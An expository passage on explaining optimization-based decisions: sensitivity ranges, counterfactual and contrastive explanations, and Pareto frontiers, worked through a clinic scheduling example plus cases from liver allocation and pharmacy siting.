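Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues (2025) agree that existing explanation techniques take expertise to use, but they treat this as a problem of access. Their system, OptiChat, lets people ask questions in ordinary language. A language model picks the analysis, a solver runs it, and the language model explains the result. In one example, a user asks how a seasonal drop in orders will affect profit and learns that each lost order costs $86.30. OptiChat uses shadow prices only for small changes in linear programs and solves the problem again for larger ones.

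Few studies have tested whether sensitivity analysis helps lay people. In *It Was a Magical Box* (2025), Lawless and colleagues interviewed 15 people who build optimization models, rather than people affected by the results. *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (2023) tested explanations on users, though not shadow prices or ranges. It compared two kinds of explanation in groups of about 20. In one setting, users rated their understanding of the model at 3.95 on average with one kind and 2.67 with the other. In a second setting, the ratings were 3.36 and 3.10, so an explanation that works well for one problem may add little for another.

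Kurtz and colleagues' paper includes the example of a food supplier who wants to know how far her price must fall before an aid programme buys from her. In a linear program, ordinary ranging gives exactly this figure, but it is not enough if she could change her price and the nutrients in her product together.

The value of another hour is useful to the manager who can pay for it, but it means little to Rosa, since at w = 1 the ninth and tenth hours would go to other people. The position of the jump means more to her if someone explains in plain words that the clinic counts a hard-to-treat patient as worth two ordinary patients, and that it would treat her if it counted her as worth more than two and a third. She can then argue about whether two is fair, without learning linear programming.

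### Quantities that nobody varied

Sensitivity analysis varies only the numbers that someone has made into parameters, and only within the ranges someone chooses. If the clinic tests w between 0.8 and 1.2, it can truthfully report that the plan never changed, even if a value outside that range would change it. An overseer should therefore ask which numbers were varied and over what ranges.

A longer list doesn't solve the whole problem. If the analyst forgot the set-up hour, varying w would only show how the wrong model responds to w. Varying w also wouldn't show that some patients never reached the clinic's list because nobody referred them. In Boston's school choice system, nobody varied one step in the procedure, the order in which schools filled their reserved and open places. In the United States, varying the weights in a scoring rule for donated lungs could not reveal an error in the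 simulator used to test the rule.

Analysts can also remove each constraint in turn, which pyoptexplain supports. This can show that a rule worsens the result far more than anyone realized, but it doesn't reveal constraints that nobody wrote down.

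## Counterfactual explanations of an optimizer's decision

A counterfactual explanation of an optimizer's decision identifies a smallest change in the problem's data that would have produced the outcome the person asked about. *Counterfactual Explanations for Optimization-Based Decisions in the Context of the GDPR* (Korikov, Shleyfman and Beck, 2021) gives the example of a patient who has to wait three months for an appointment and asks why she can't come next month. The explanation is that her recorded urgency was 3, and the system would have booked her for next month if her urgency had been 5.

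Counterfactual explanations come from machine learning. Kurtz and colleagues recount the standard example, a loan applicant who learns that he would have got the loan with €1,500 more in salary and €900 more in the bank. The lender can work this out from the applicant's file alone. But an optimizer compares whole plans, so a change in one person's data helps that person only if it changes which plan comes out best.

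### The parts of the question

A counterfactual question has four parts. The present problem is the one the optimizer solved, with its actual data. The favoured solutions are the plans with the property the person wants, which for Rosa means every selection of patients that includes her. The changeable parameters are the numbers the explanation may alter, each within a stated range. The distance measures how large a change is, and researchers often calculate it by adding up the changes in all the numbers.

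Let p̂ be the present data, P the permitted alternatives, D the set of favoured solutions, and B(p) the set of best plans for data p. The task is then:

minimize distance(p, p̂) over all p in P

subject to a condition that ties B(p) to D.

Somebody has to choose each part, and the choice of distance alone can change the answer. At w = 1, Rosa would have had a chance if w had been a third higher, if the set-up had taken no time instead of an hour, or if the day had been three hours longer. The change in w is the smallest by any reasonable measure. If the clinic rules out changes to w, removing the set-up time is the smaller change in hours (one against three), but lengthening the day is the smaller change in percentage terms (37.5% against 100%). Whoever picks the distance therefore decides whether Rosa hears about slow preparation or short opening hours.

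### Weak, strong and relative explanations

Kurtz and colleagues distinguish three kinds of explanation, partly because several plans can tie for best:

- A weak explanation makes at least one best plan a favoured one: B(p) ∩ D ≠ ∅.
- A strong explanation makes every best plan a favoured one: B(p) ⊆ D, where B(p) is not empty.
- A relative explanation makes some favoured plan x reach a fixed target t, whether or not x is the best plan: score(x, p) ≥ t.

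For Rosa at w = 1, with the clinic's present score of 8 as the target, the smallest changes are:

| Number changed | Present value | Relative | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours in the day | 8 | 9 | 11 | 16 |
| Weight w | 1 | 4/3 | 4/3 | Anything above 4/3 |
| Set-up time | 1 hour | 0 | 0 | None exists |

With an eleven-hour day, the clinic can score at most 10, with or without Rosa. Plans with and without her also tie for the best score at every longer length up to fifteen hours. At sixteen hours, every best plan includes her, because the clinic can then treat all three hard-to-treat patients and nine ordinary ones for 15 points, while no plan without her scores more than 14. The clinic would therefore be overstating a weak explanation if it told Rosa that it would have treated her had the day been three hours longer, when it could say only that it might have.

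At w = 4/3, (8,0) and (4,3) tie, so this explanation is weak too. There is no smallest increase that gives a strong explanation, because every value above 4/3 works but 4/3 itself does not. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by letting the numbers change only in fixed steps. In steps of 0.1, the answer is w = 1.4, where (4,3) scores 8.2 and (8,0) scores 8.

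The relative explanation answers a manager's question better than it answers Rosa's. With nine hours, the clinic could treat her and still score 8, so one extra hour would make up for including her. But the optimizer would not include her, because it could score 9 by treating nine ordinary patients.

Suppose one of the two ordinary patients left out of the plan asks the same question. The nearest weak explanation is no change, since some of the tied plans already include her. Korikov and colleagues exclude this case from their method because they see no meaningful explanation for it. Kurtz and colleagues would add an explanation based on criteria outside the model. If the clinic has no such criteria, the true answer is that the software happened to pick another plan.

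She could still ask for a strong explanation, which is that a ten-hour day would have been enough. The clinic would then certainly treat all ten ordinary patients, including her. With eleven hours, it might leave her out again, because plans that include hard-to-treat patients would tie with the plan that treats all ten. She would be certain of a place again only once the day reached seventeen hours, which is enough to treat everyone. The explanation therefore doesn't mean that any day of ten hours or more would have been enough.

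### Checking an explanation and finding one

Checking a proposed weak explanation takes two solves. Using the changed data, the analyst finds the best score overall, then the best score among favoured plans. If the two are equal, the explanation is valid. A strong explanation needs a third solve to find the best score among all other plans, which must be lower. For Rosa, the three scores are 10, 10 and 10 with an eleven-hour day and 15, 15 and 14 with a sixteen-hour day, so both changes are valid weak explanations but only the sixteen-hour day is a strong one.

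An auditor with the data and a solver can test any explanation the clinic gives. It is usually much harder to show that no smaller change would have worked.

Inverse optimization and bilevel optimization both deal with problems of this kind. Inverse optimization starts from a complete plan and looks for the smallest change in the objective that would make it the best plan. Rosa's question doesn't specify a complete plan, because she doesn't care who else the clinic treats. Bilevel optimization nests one problem inside another, so that an outer program chooses the changed data and an inner program finds the best plan for that data. The outer program can break ties between best plans in Rosa's favor when looking for a weak explanation, but it must break them against her when looking for a strong one.

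In the simplest case, only the value of the person who asks can change. Korikov and colleagues prove that the analyst then needs to solve the problem only once more, with that person guaranteed a place. The person's value has to rise by exactly as much as the best score drops. At w = 1, the best plan with Rosa scores 7 instead of 8, so her value would have to rise from 2 to 3 just for that plan to tie with the best plan without her.

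Questions about time, such as why an appointment isn't earlier, need a few more solves. Raising a patient's urgency never makes an early enough appointment harder to get, so the analyst can find the lowest urgency that works by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. For 1,000 values, this takes about ten halvings. Neither shortcut works for numbers that appear in the constraints, such as the length of Rosa's appointment.

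People may also ask about several decisions together. Korikov and Beck (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Inverse Constraint Programming*, first find the best plan that gives the group what it wants, then use inverse optimization to make that plan best. If all three hard-to-treat patients ask why the clinic didn't treat them, the method runs like this:

1. Solve the problem with all three patients included. The best plan is (4,3), with 7 points.
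2. Start with the present values, 2 points for each of the three, and solve without requiring them. The solver finds (8,0), which scores 8, so put it on a list of rivals.
3. Find the smallest change in the three values that brings (4,3) level with every rival on the list. The values must add up to 7 instead of 6.
4. Give the extra point to Rosa, for example, and solve again. The best score is 8, which (4,3) now reaches, so the search ends.

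The extra point could also go to either of the other two patients, or be split equally among all three. These explanations are equally short, so the program has to break a tie between them, as it did between plans, and it returns whichever it finds first.

### When the constraints can change

For linear programs, Kurtz and colleagues found that a relative explanation takes about as long to compute as the original solution, even when numbers in the constraints can change. Weak and strong explanations appear intractable to compute. The changes that work may form separate regions, as with the ordinary patient's ten and seventeen hours, so a program that searches outward from one valid explanation can miss a closer one in another region.

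When decisions must be whole numbers, the problem remains manageable if only one limit can change. Engelhardt and colleagues note that the analyst can then try the limit's values, starting with those closest to the current one, and check each by running the solver twice. The clinic would try nine hours, then ten, then eleven. The number of checks depends on how many values lie in the permitted range, and each check may be slow.

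If the numbers inside a constraint can change, even deciding whether any explanation exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ. This class contains questions of the form "is there a choice that no reply can defeat?". Here the choice is a change to the data, and the reply is a rival plan that beats all the favoured ones. No known method answers such questions quickly, even with unlimited access to a perfect solver for ordinary integer programs.

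Engelhardt and colleagues prove that this holds for both weak and strong explanations, even when only one constraint can change. Their proof uses a game in which one player removes a few items, and the other then tries to reach a target value by packing a knapsack with what is left. Making an item too heavy to fit has the same effect as removing it, so finding a change to the weights that keeps the best load below the target is the same as winning the game as the first player.

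The exact method for a single constraint takes each score a favoured plan could have and looks for the smallest change that keeps a favoured plan with that score possible while making every better plan impossible. It stops when no remaining score could give a smaller change. On knapsack problems with up to 40 items, it found optimal explanations within a few hours. It would therefore be practical for the clinic's thirteen patients, but not for a city's school assignment.

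Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten (2026) present a faster method without the guarantee in *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization*. They make random changes to the data and solve the problem twice for each change to see whether that change works. They then train a decision tree to separate the changes that work from those that don't. Each split in the tree tests whether a particular plan would still be permitted under the changed data. Within the promising branches, the program computes the change nearest to the present data, then tries to move it closer still.

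They tested this on 159 knapsack questions with 10 to 40 items. Both methods found an explanation for 125 of them. On these, the exact method took a median of 989 seconds and the faster method took 21. The median size of the change was 36 with the exact method and 37 with the faster one, a difference of less than 3%. The comparison slightly favours the faster method, which could use fractions where the exact one had to use whole numbers. The faster method also handles changes to many constraints at once. In a test on where to open facilities, with 50 customers and up to 50 possible sites, 18 of 100 questions got no explanation.

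The missing answers are a bigger concern for oversight than the 3%. In 13 of the 159 knapsack questions, the exact method found an explanation and the faster one did not. The faster method also can't prove that no explanation exists. If a district asks why it has no health centre and is told that the program found no change that would have opened one, it could easily conclude that its case was hopeless. The agency should say that the search failed and that such a change may still exist.

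### Reasons instead of changes

Rosa may be less interested in what would have changed the result than in what stood in her way. A contrastive explanation tells her why the clinic chose its plan rather than one that includes her. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, produce such explanations from the constraints that conflict with the person's wish. For Rosa, the method works as follows:

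1. Turn her question into a constraint, that the clinic treats Rosa.
2. Add a constraint that the plan must score at least 8, as the present one does.
3. Let the solver confirm that no plan meets all the constraints, and extract an irreducible infeasible subsystem. This is a set of constraints that cannot all hold together, although dropping any one of them would remove the conflict.
4. Attach a prepared sentence to each constraint in the set and link the constraints that share a variable. The result is called a graph of reasons.

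The four constraints in Rosa's set are her treatment, the set-up hour it requires, the eight-hour limit and the score of 8. Treating her uses an hour for set-up, and the remaining seven hours can earn at most seven points, while the present plan earns eight. Rosa learns about the set-up hour, which an explanation about w would not have included.

In *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, a later paper, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) use a language model to turn the graph into a paragraph. They tested this on project schedules and on degree plans for an Australian university, where a student might ask why a course isn't in the fourth semester. They gave GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken, either the full graph or the same constraints as an unconnected list. With the graph, its explanations of degree plans included 84% of the reasons on average,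 compared with 64% with the list. For project schedules, the figures were 85% and 69%. The list was enough when there were fewer than five reasons.

The graph also guards against invented reasons. The researchers asked why a programming course was not in the third semester, although a plan with the course there would have been just as good. Given only the plan and the data, the language model falsely replied that the move would break the prerequisites of later courses. The constraint method found no conflict and correctly reported a tie. The omitted ordinary patient could also have been included in an equally good plan, and a chatbot without a solver could easily give her a convincing but false reason for leaving her out.

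Extracting the conflicting constraints is fast enough to be practical. It took about a hundredth of a second for most questions about degree plans. For project schedules, the median was 3.3 seconds, compared with 31.2 seconds to solve the original problem.

A complete account of one conflict can still leave out another. A course might clash with two rules, and the solver may report only one of them, so a student exempted from the reported rule would still be blocked by the other. The 84% is a share of only the reasons in the one set the solver extracted. An expert also has to write the prepared sentences for each type of constraint, and neither the solver nor the language model would detect a sentence that misdescribed the rule.

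### Whose data the explanation changes

The smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the decision may have nothing to do with the person who asked. Fritz and Bukhsh (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation*, study the question "why was this generator not dispatched?". In their example network, the cheapest of five generators runs at about 234 megawatts, although it could produce 500. A user asks why it isn't running at 400 or more. For that to happen, demand at one other point in the network would have had to be 190 megawatts instead of 140.

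This is useful to a regulator who suspects that the operator unfairly passed over a cheap generator. It also helps avoid wrongly blaming the power line with the highest shadow price, because the extra demand relieves a different line. The generator's owner can't act on it, however, because he doesn't control how much electricity other people use. Fritz and Bukhsh chose to let only demand vary, but say the same approach could vary the generators' price offers instead. That would give the owner an answer he could act on.

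Matching procedures produce answers of this kind too. In the three-pupil example, Ben wants the seat at North that Ana holds. He would have got it if he had ranked above Cleo in North's priorities, even without ranking above Ana. Deferred acceptance would then have rejected Cleo at North at once, Ben would have stayed there, and Ana would have kept her first choice, South. Cleo kept Ben out of North but ended up with her last choice. Ben couldn't have guessed this from the final assignment, and the school could hardly explain it to him without revealing something about Cleo.

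Korikov and colleagues therefore allow changes only to the data of the person who asks. This protects other people's privacy, and they argue that an explanation based on other people's characteristics has limited value. The person can then accept the decision, try to change her data (for example, by getting a second opinion on how urgent her case is), or argue that the system shouldn't use that number in this way. All this assumes that she knows the number and understands how the clinic arrived at it.

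The restriction has a drawback that they don't discuss. If only Rosa's data can change, every possible explanation attributes the problem to her. She can be told that she would have had to count for more or need less time, but never that the clinic could have stayed open longer or shortened the set-up. The organization that runs the optimizer usually decides which parameters can change, and it has an obvious interest in excluding its own choices.

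Explanations that people can act on also invite gaming. This can be welcome, since a food supplier who cuts her price to win an aid programme's order leaves the programme better off. Korikov and Beck imagine a manufacturer who learns that two parts would arrive on the days he wanted if he paid $50 and $30 for higher priority. But a patient who hears that an urgency of 5 would have got her an earlier appointment has a reason to exaggerate her symptoms, and her doctor has a reason to write down a 5, even though her health hasn't changed. An agency should be freer with explanations about facts it can verify than about numbers that depend on someone's judgement or honesty.

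Even honest people may find that the advice no longer works. The answer Rosa received holds for the thirteen patients who came that day. If she returns next week with a value of 3, other patients will be competing for the hours, and she may need a different value. Advice can also fail because too many people follow it. The clinic could truthfully tell each of the two omitted ordinary patients that it would certainly have treated her if she had counted for 2 points instead of 1. But if all ten ordinary patients raised their values to 2, there would still be only eight places for ten people with equal claims.

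### From single answers to the rule

An overseer who tries to learn the rule by collecting individual explanations can be misled even when each one is correct. In the clinic, each of the three hard-to-treat patients, asking alone, is told that she would have had to count as three ordinary patients. An overseer who read all three answers could reasonably conclude that the clinic would have to value each of these patients at 3 before treating any of them. In fact, 2⅓ is enough if it applies to all three, because they share the set-up hour. Together, the answers suggest raising the value by a whole point, which is three times the increase needed.

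It is better to ask about the rule directly. The favoured solutions could be all plans that treat at least one hard-to-treat patient, rather than a particular patient, with w as the only changeable parameter. The answer is again 4/3, the weight at which the clinic's plan jumps from treating none of these patients to treating all three. An explanation for any single patient would not have revealed that jump.

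Collecting individual answers also takes a lot of computing time, because even the fastest method needs one extra solve per person. If a district's problem takes an hour to solve and 5,000 families ask, a single machine would need almost seven months. Families who complain would probably get priority, and they may not be the ones the rule treats worst.

A counterfactual also assumes the model is right. Goerigk and colleagues warn that the word "optimal" can give "a false sense of explainability", since two reasonable models of the same problem can have different best plans. If the clinic's analyst had left out the set-up hour, every way of filling the day would tie at w = 1, and Rosa would hear, falsely, that nothing needed to change for her to get a place, even though the mathematics was correct.

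### Tests with real users

Nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from proofs and computer experiments. Korikov and colleagues present only theory. Korikov and Beck, Kurtz and colleagues, Engelhardt and colleagues, and Goerigk and colleagues measured how well their methods computed explanations, and Fritz and Bukhsh compared speed and accuracy. None of these experiments shows whether a patient, a supplier or a power company understood the result.

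Lera-Leri and colleagues measured the readability of their explanations with a formula that uses sentence length and long words to estimate how many years of formal education a reader needs. The estimate was almost 21 years for explanations of degree plans and nearly 16 for those of project schedules. The formula is crude, and long course titles may have inflated the degree-plan figure, but 21 years is more education than most undergraduates have. The researchers had not yet asked students to judge how useful and satisfying the explanations are, but planned to.

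*Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* is one of the few papers to test its explanations on users, but the test measured how well people felt they understood. An overseer would want to know whether explanations help people spot decisions that broke the rule, and feeling that they understand could even make people worse at this.

Kurtz and colleagues mention that Dutch railway staff objected strongly to the first schedules from a new planning system in 2006, which they found boring because every day was much the same. The staff accepted later schedules after the planners explained the result better. But the planners had also made the schedules more varied, so nobody can say how much the explanation contributed. The complaint was more useful than any counterfactual could have been, because the planners learned from it that their objective was missing something.

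### Rules people can read from the start

Organizations can avoid much of this work by using a rule that people can read before it takes effect. Goerigk and Hartisch proposed a method that chooses a small set of plans in advance, along with a short decision tree for choosing among them based on the kind of day. Other researchers have used simple formulas that calculate a plan from the data.

Suppose the clinic keeps w at 1.5 and posts this rule: "If three hard-to-treat patients are waiting, we treat all three and one ordinary patient. Otherwise we treat up to eight ordinary patients." Rosa can read it, predict what will happen to her and check afterwards whether the clinic followed it. She can also see, without any mathematics, that her chances depend on whether two other hard-to-treat patients turn up, and she may well object to that.

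This rule scores as well as the optimizer on any day with at least eight ordinary patients and no more than three hard-to-treat ones. But on a day with five ordinary patients and Rosa, the clinic would treat the five, send Rosa home and leave three hours empty, for a score of 5. The optimizer would treat all six and score 7.5. Adding a sentence about spare hours would fix this case, but each such fix lengthens the rule, and a rule with forty exceptions is no easier to read than a formula.

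Goerigk and colleagues accept that interpretable methods often require simplifications and can give worse solutions than a commercial solver. How much worse depends on the problem, so an organization should run both the readable rule and the optimizer on last year's cases and compare the scores, as well as who gained and who lost. A clinic might gladly treat two fewer patients a year to have a rule everyone can check, but if the rule would have treated two fewer every day, the patients who lost their places would have good reason to prefer the optimizer.

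The comparison also helps a clinic that keeps its optimizer. A reviewer with little time could start with the days when the two methods disagree, because those are the days when the optimizer's extra complexity changes somebody's treatment.

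## Computing and displaying the tradeoffs

Sensitivity analysis and counterfactual explanations both start from a plan the optimizer has already chosen. A committee that hasn't yet decided how much weight to give hard-to-treat patients needs to see the clinic's other options and what it would give up by choosing each one.

### Domination and the frontier

One plan dominates another if it does at least as well on every aim and better on at least one. If the clinic's aims are again the number of all patients treated and the number of hard-to-treat patients treated, (6,1) dominates (5,1), because it treats one more patient and just as many hard-to-treat ones. The tradeoff frontier consists of the plans that no permitted plan dominates. If z₁, …, zₘ are the aims, all to be maximized, a plan x is on the frontier when there is no permitted plan x′ with

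zᵢ(x′) ≥ zᵢ(x) for every i, and zⱼ(x′) > zⱼ(x) for at least one j.

The 3,466 selections that fit into the clinic's day produce only 21 different pairs of totals. If only these two aims matter, the committee can ignore 17 of those pairs and consider just the four on the frontier: (8,0), (6,1), (5,2) and (4,3).

### Why weights miss the compromises

Scoring plans by a weighted total of the aims, as the clinic's objective does, is called the weighted-sum method. With positive weights, the method always picks a plan on the frontier, but some plans on the frontier are out of its reach. The clinic's two compromises, (6,1) and (5,2), are not best at any w, and the proof takes a few lines:

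- (6,1) scores 6 + w. To match the 8 points of (8,0), it needs w ≥ 2. To match (4,3), it needs 6 + w ≥ 4 + 3w, so w ≤ 1.
- (5,2) scores 5 + 2w. To match (8,0), it needs w ≥ 1.5. To match (4,3), it needs w ≤ 1.

No value of w meets both conditions in either case, so a committee that only adjusts w may conclude that there are no options between the two extremes.

No value of w selects the compromises, (6,1) and (5,2), because for each of them some mixture of the extremes is better. Choosing (8,0) two thirds of the time and (4,3) one third of the time treats 6⅔ patients on average, one of them hard to treat, which is better than (6,1). A mixture's score is the weighted average of the two plans' scores, so at every w at least one of the extremes scores higher than (6,1). The opposite mixture treats 5⅓ patients on average, two of them hard to treat, and rules out (5,2) in the same way. A plan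 is called supported if some set of weights selects it, and unsupported otherwise.

The clinic can carry out such a mixture if its hard-to-treat patients can wait. Over three days, treating one of them each day allows 18 treatments in total. Treating all three on the last day allows 8 + 8 + 4 = 20, because the clinic does the set-up only once. But if Rosa can't wait until the third day, the clinic needs the compromise that no value of w produces.

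How bad the omission can be depends on whether the aims are to be reduced or increased. Bazgan, Ruzika and colleagues (2019) prove in *The Power of the Weighted Sum Scalarization for Approximating Multiobjective Optimization Problems* that when there are two positive quantities to minimize, such as cost and delay, weights can find a substitute for every plan that is no worse on one aim and at most about twice as bad on the other. With more aims, the substitute can be worse on an aim by a factor of up to about the number of aims.

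There is no such guarantee for quantities to maximize, because a large gain on one aim can make up for a near-total loss on another. Suppose three plans score (100, 0.5), (0.5, 100) and (50, 50) on two aims. No choice of weights will select the third plan, although many committees would choose it at once, and each of the other plans scores 100 times lower on one aim. The same construction works with any number in place of 100.

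### The constraint method

The constraint method keeps one aim as the objective and turns the others into minimum requirements. If the committee requires at least two hard-to-treat patients and maximizes the total number treated, the optimizer returns (5,2). Raising the requirement one step at a time produces the whole frontier:

1. With no requirement, the optimizer returns (8,0).
2. With at least one hard-to-treat patient, it returns (6,1).
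3. With at least two, it returns (5,2).
4. With at least three, it returns (4,3).
5. No plan treats four, so the list is complete.

The method needs a tiny bonus for the goal that is set as a minimum, a precaution described in *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026). Suppose the clinic instead maximizes the number of hard-to-treat patients and requires at least three patients in total. The optimizer could treat just the three hard-to-treat patients and leave an hour empty, because an ordinary patient would add nothing to its objective. With a tiny bonus for each patient treated, it returns (4,3).

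Weights remain popular partly because replacing them with requirements can make an easy problem hard. Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2025), in *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location*, give the example of a route with two kinds of length, such as time and distance. Minimizing a weighted sum of the two is a shortest-path problem, which computers solve quickly, but deciding whether any route stays within a limit on each is NP-hard.

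### The price of fairness

The price of fairness is the share of the best achievable total that an organization gives up to meet a fairness requirement:

price of fairness = (best total without the requirement − best total with it) ÷ best total without it

If the clinic must treat at least two hard-to-treat patients, it treats five patients instead of eight, a reduction of (8 − 5) ÷ 8, or 37.5%. Requiring one hard-to-treat patient reduces the total by 25%, and requiring all three reduces it by 50%.

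These percentages depend on what the clinic counts. If it counts hours of treatment instead of patients, (8,0) provides eight hours and each of the other three plans provides seven, since the only time lost is the set-up hour. The loss is then 12.5%, whether the clinic requires one, two or three hard-to-treat patients. Both ways of counting are correct, so an official could make the requirement's effect look smaller or larger by choosing between them.

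### Frontiers too large to read

Most frontiers have more than four plans. In Ceyhan's test problems, which involve choosing items to fit a limited space, the frontier had an average of 162 plans with two aims and 4,928 with three. *Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization* (2020) notes that for virtually every problem with multiple aims, the number of plans on the frontier can grow exponentially in the worst case.

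One remedy is to keep a shorter list that contains a close substitute for every plan. Suppose each plan is scored from 1 to 1,000 on two aims. The analyst divides the range of the first aim into 73 steps of 10% and keeps only the plan in each step that scores best on the second. Any plan left out is at most 10% better than its substitute on the first aim, and no better on the second.

With two aims, the list has at most 73 plans. A third aim raises the limit to 5,329, one plan for each pair of steps, and a fourth raises it to 389,017. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved in 2000 that, for a fixed number of aims, such a list never has to grow faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, but it can be computed quickly only for some problems. According to *One-Exact Approximate Pareto Sets* (2019), for many two-aim problems an efficient method finds a list at most three times as long as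 the shortest possible.

Gupta and colleagues shorten the list further. Their "portfolio" needs only one good plan for each objective in a stated family, rather than a substitute for every plan. A plan is good if its value is within a chosen factor of the best possible. If the family contains all weighted sums of the aims, the portfolio can still grow exponentially with the number of aims. But if the family runs from minimizing everyone's total travel to minimizing travel for the worst-off group, the portfolio grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. The researchers say that in practice officials might choose among three to five plans.

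They tested this on pharmacies in Mississippi, adding ten to the 206 that three large chains already ran. They counted "medical deserts", poor neighbourhoods more than 2 miles from a chain pharmacy in towns, or more than 10 in the countryside. Every plan in the portfolio cut the number from 348 to between 297 and 305. The plans are nearly equal by this count, but they affect particular groups very differently. For poor rural residents of one congressional district, the plan that minimized total travel cut the average distance by 14%, while the plan for the worst-off group cut it by 0.63%.

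A portfolio's guarantee covers only the family of objectives that someone chose. For the clinic, (8,0) and (4,3) form a perfect portfolio for every value of w, but that portfolio includes neither compromise.

### Choosing a few plans to show

An analyst who already has the whole frontier can pick a fixed number of plans to represent it. Boehmer and Wittmann (2025), in *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization*, compare three ways of judging such a selection. All three measure the distance between two plans by adding up their differences on each aim, so (8,0) and (5,2) are 3 + 2 = 5 apart. If the committee has time to look at only two of the clinic's four plans, the measures give different answers:

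| Measure | What the selection should achieve | Plans shown |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformity | The two closest selected plans are as far apart as possible | (8,0) and (4,3) |
| Coverage | No omitted plan is far from its nearest selected plan | (8,0) and (5,2) |
| Directed coverage | As coverage, but counting only the aims on which the omitted plan is better | (8,0) with either (5,2) or (4,3) |

The choice of measure looks technical, but it determines whether the committee sees a compromise or the plan that treats all three hard-to-treat patients.

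If the analyst's program selects plans by uniformity or coverage, it may also drop a plan because that plan improved, since the improvement can move it closer to another plan. Boehmer and Wittmann designed directed coverage to prevent this. On 19 benchmark problems, selections made with the two older measures typically scored more than 50% worse on directed coverage than selections made with directed coverage itself.

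A computer can quickly find the best selection by any of the three measures when there are two aims, but with three aims the problem is NP-hard for every measure. More aims also make domination rarer, so the frontier rules out fewer options. If the clinic added free time at the end of the day as a third aim, all 21 pairs of totals would be on the frontier, including the pair for the plan that treats nobody.

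### Curves, parallel lines and tables

A simple chart is enough to show the tradeoff between two aims. Each plan is a point, and the frontier is the outer edge of the points. The slope between neighbouring points on the frontier is the amount of one aim given up for each unit gained in the other. Planners have used curves like this to discuss school start times.

With more aims, an analyst can draw a chart for every pair, but eight aims need 28 charts. *An Exploratory Study on Visual Exploration of Model Simulations* (2019) points out that viewers of such a grid can't see at once which plans dominate which. A parallel coordinates plot shows all the aims in one chart. Each aim has a vertical axis, and each plan is a line that crosses each axis at the plan's value for that aim. On a plot of the clinic's two aims, all four lines would cross one another, because every plan that treats more patients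 in total treats fewer hard-to-treat ones. Viewers can easily see such conflicts only between neighbouring axes, so the order of the axes matters.

Linked displays combine these pictures with a table. *ParetoLens* (2025) links parallel coordinates to a data table and to maps that place similar plans near each other. LineUp, an interactive table described in *EventColumn* (2026), draws each value as a bar inside its cell and lets the user sort the rows and change the weights. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (2023) reports that most tools offer only fixed pictures.

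### The curves for liver distribution

A policy for distributing donated livers has to balance how sick patients are against how far the organ must travel. UNOS, which ran the US transplant network, explains in *Improving access for liver allocation* that the old policy relied on 57 local areas and 11 regions with inconsistent boundaries. Patients in some places had to become much sicker than patients elsewhere before they got a liver.

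Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, published an online tool for comparing possible replacements. One family of policies ranks most patients by a single formula:

score = MELD − λ × distance to the donor hospital

MELD is a standard measure of how urgently a patient needs a liver. If λ is 0, the formula ignores distance, so livers are offered first to the sickest patients nationwide. A larger λ keeps livers closer to the donor. Other families of policies use circles around the donor hospital or redraw the districts.

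λ is a setting in the policy and, unlike the clinic's w, does not represent how much one aim counts against another. Only simulation can show its effect on deaths or fairness. The researchers ran each policy 20 times on patient and organ records from 2010 and 2011 and averaged the results. Plotting two of these averages against each other for many values of λ gives a tradeoff curve for the whole family of policies.

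The tool reports deaths, transport distance and time, the share of livers that travel by air, and the variance of the median MELD score at transplant. A high variance means that patients in some areas must be much sicker than patients in others before they get a transplant. The tool also breaks down deaths and transplants by age, gender, race and area. Users can compare these results with those of the policy then in force and the main proposals for replacing it, and see whether an official proposal does worse on both axes than some other policy.

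A committee that argued only about λ could overlook a larger improvement, because changing λ only moves the policy along the curve, while better predictions can move the whole curve. The tool lets users replace MELD with a machine-learned prediction of which patients will die or become too sick for a transplant within three months. Bertsimas and colleagues report that in simulations of the 11-district policy, this change prevented an average of 418 deaths a year.

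The curves also depend on the accuracy of the simulation. The United States later adopted a circle-based policy called acuity circles. *Improving Broader Sharing to Address Geographic Inequity in Liver Transplantation* models how patients change which organs they accept when the policy changes, and predicts past behaviour more precisely than the standard liver simulator. It finds that acuity circles led to more refused offers and less benefit from transplants than the previous policy, with similar geographic fairness. A point that looks good on a simulated curve may therefore be a poor choice in practice. The same risk applies to the simulated frontiers used for donated lungs.

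### How well people read the displays

Most user studies test whether people can read a chart, which is easier to measure than whether they choose well from it. *A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task* (2021) describes a comparison of five kinds of display in which tables were the most accurate, fastest and most preferred for looking up a value. In a second comparison, parallel coordinates were the most accurate for this task, while tables were quick and familiar.

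The number of aims matters more when people compare whole plans. *Visualization Psychology for Eye Tracking Evaluation* (2022) describes an experiment in which participants judged which of two points was closer to a third. Scatterplots worked well in two dimensions, but as the number of dimensions rose to eight, participants did significantly better with parallel coordinates.

*EventColumn* cites a study by Dimara and colleagues in which tables slightly outperformed both parallel coordinates and scatterplots for choosing among options with several attributes. The small difference suggests a committee loses little by using a plain table, which its members already know how to read. Other research has found an attraction effect on scatterplots, in which adding an option that nobody should pick makes a similar but better option more popular. If the clinic's chart included (5,1), for example,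 more people might choose (6,1). This is a reason to leave dominated plans off the main chart.

None of these studies shows whether officials or patients who use a frontier choose a policy they still support once they see its effects. There appears to be no published user test of the liver tool.

### Stating aspirations and seeing the answer

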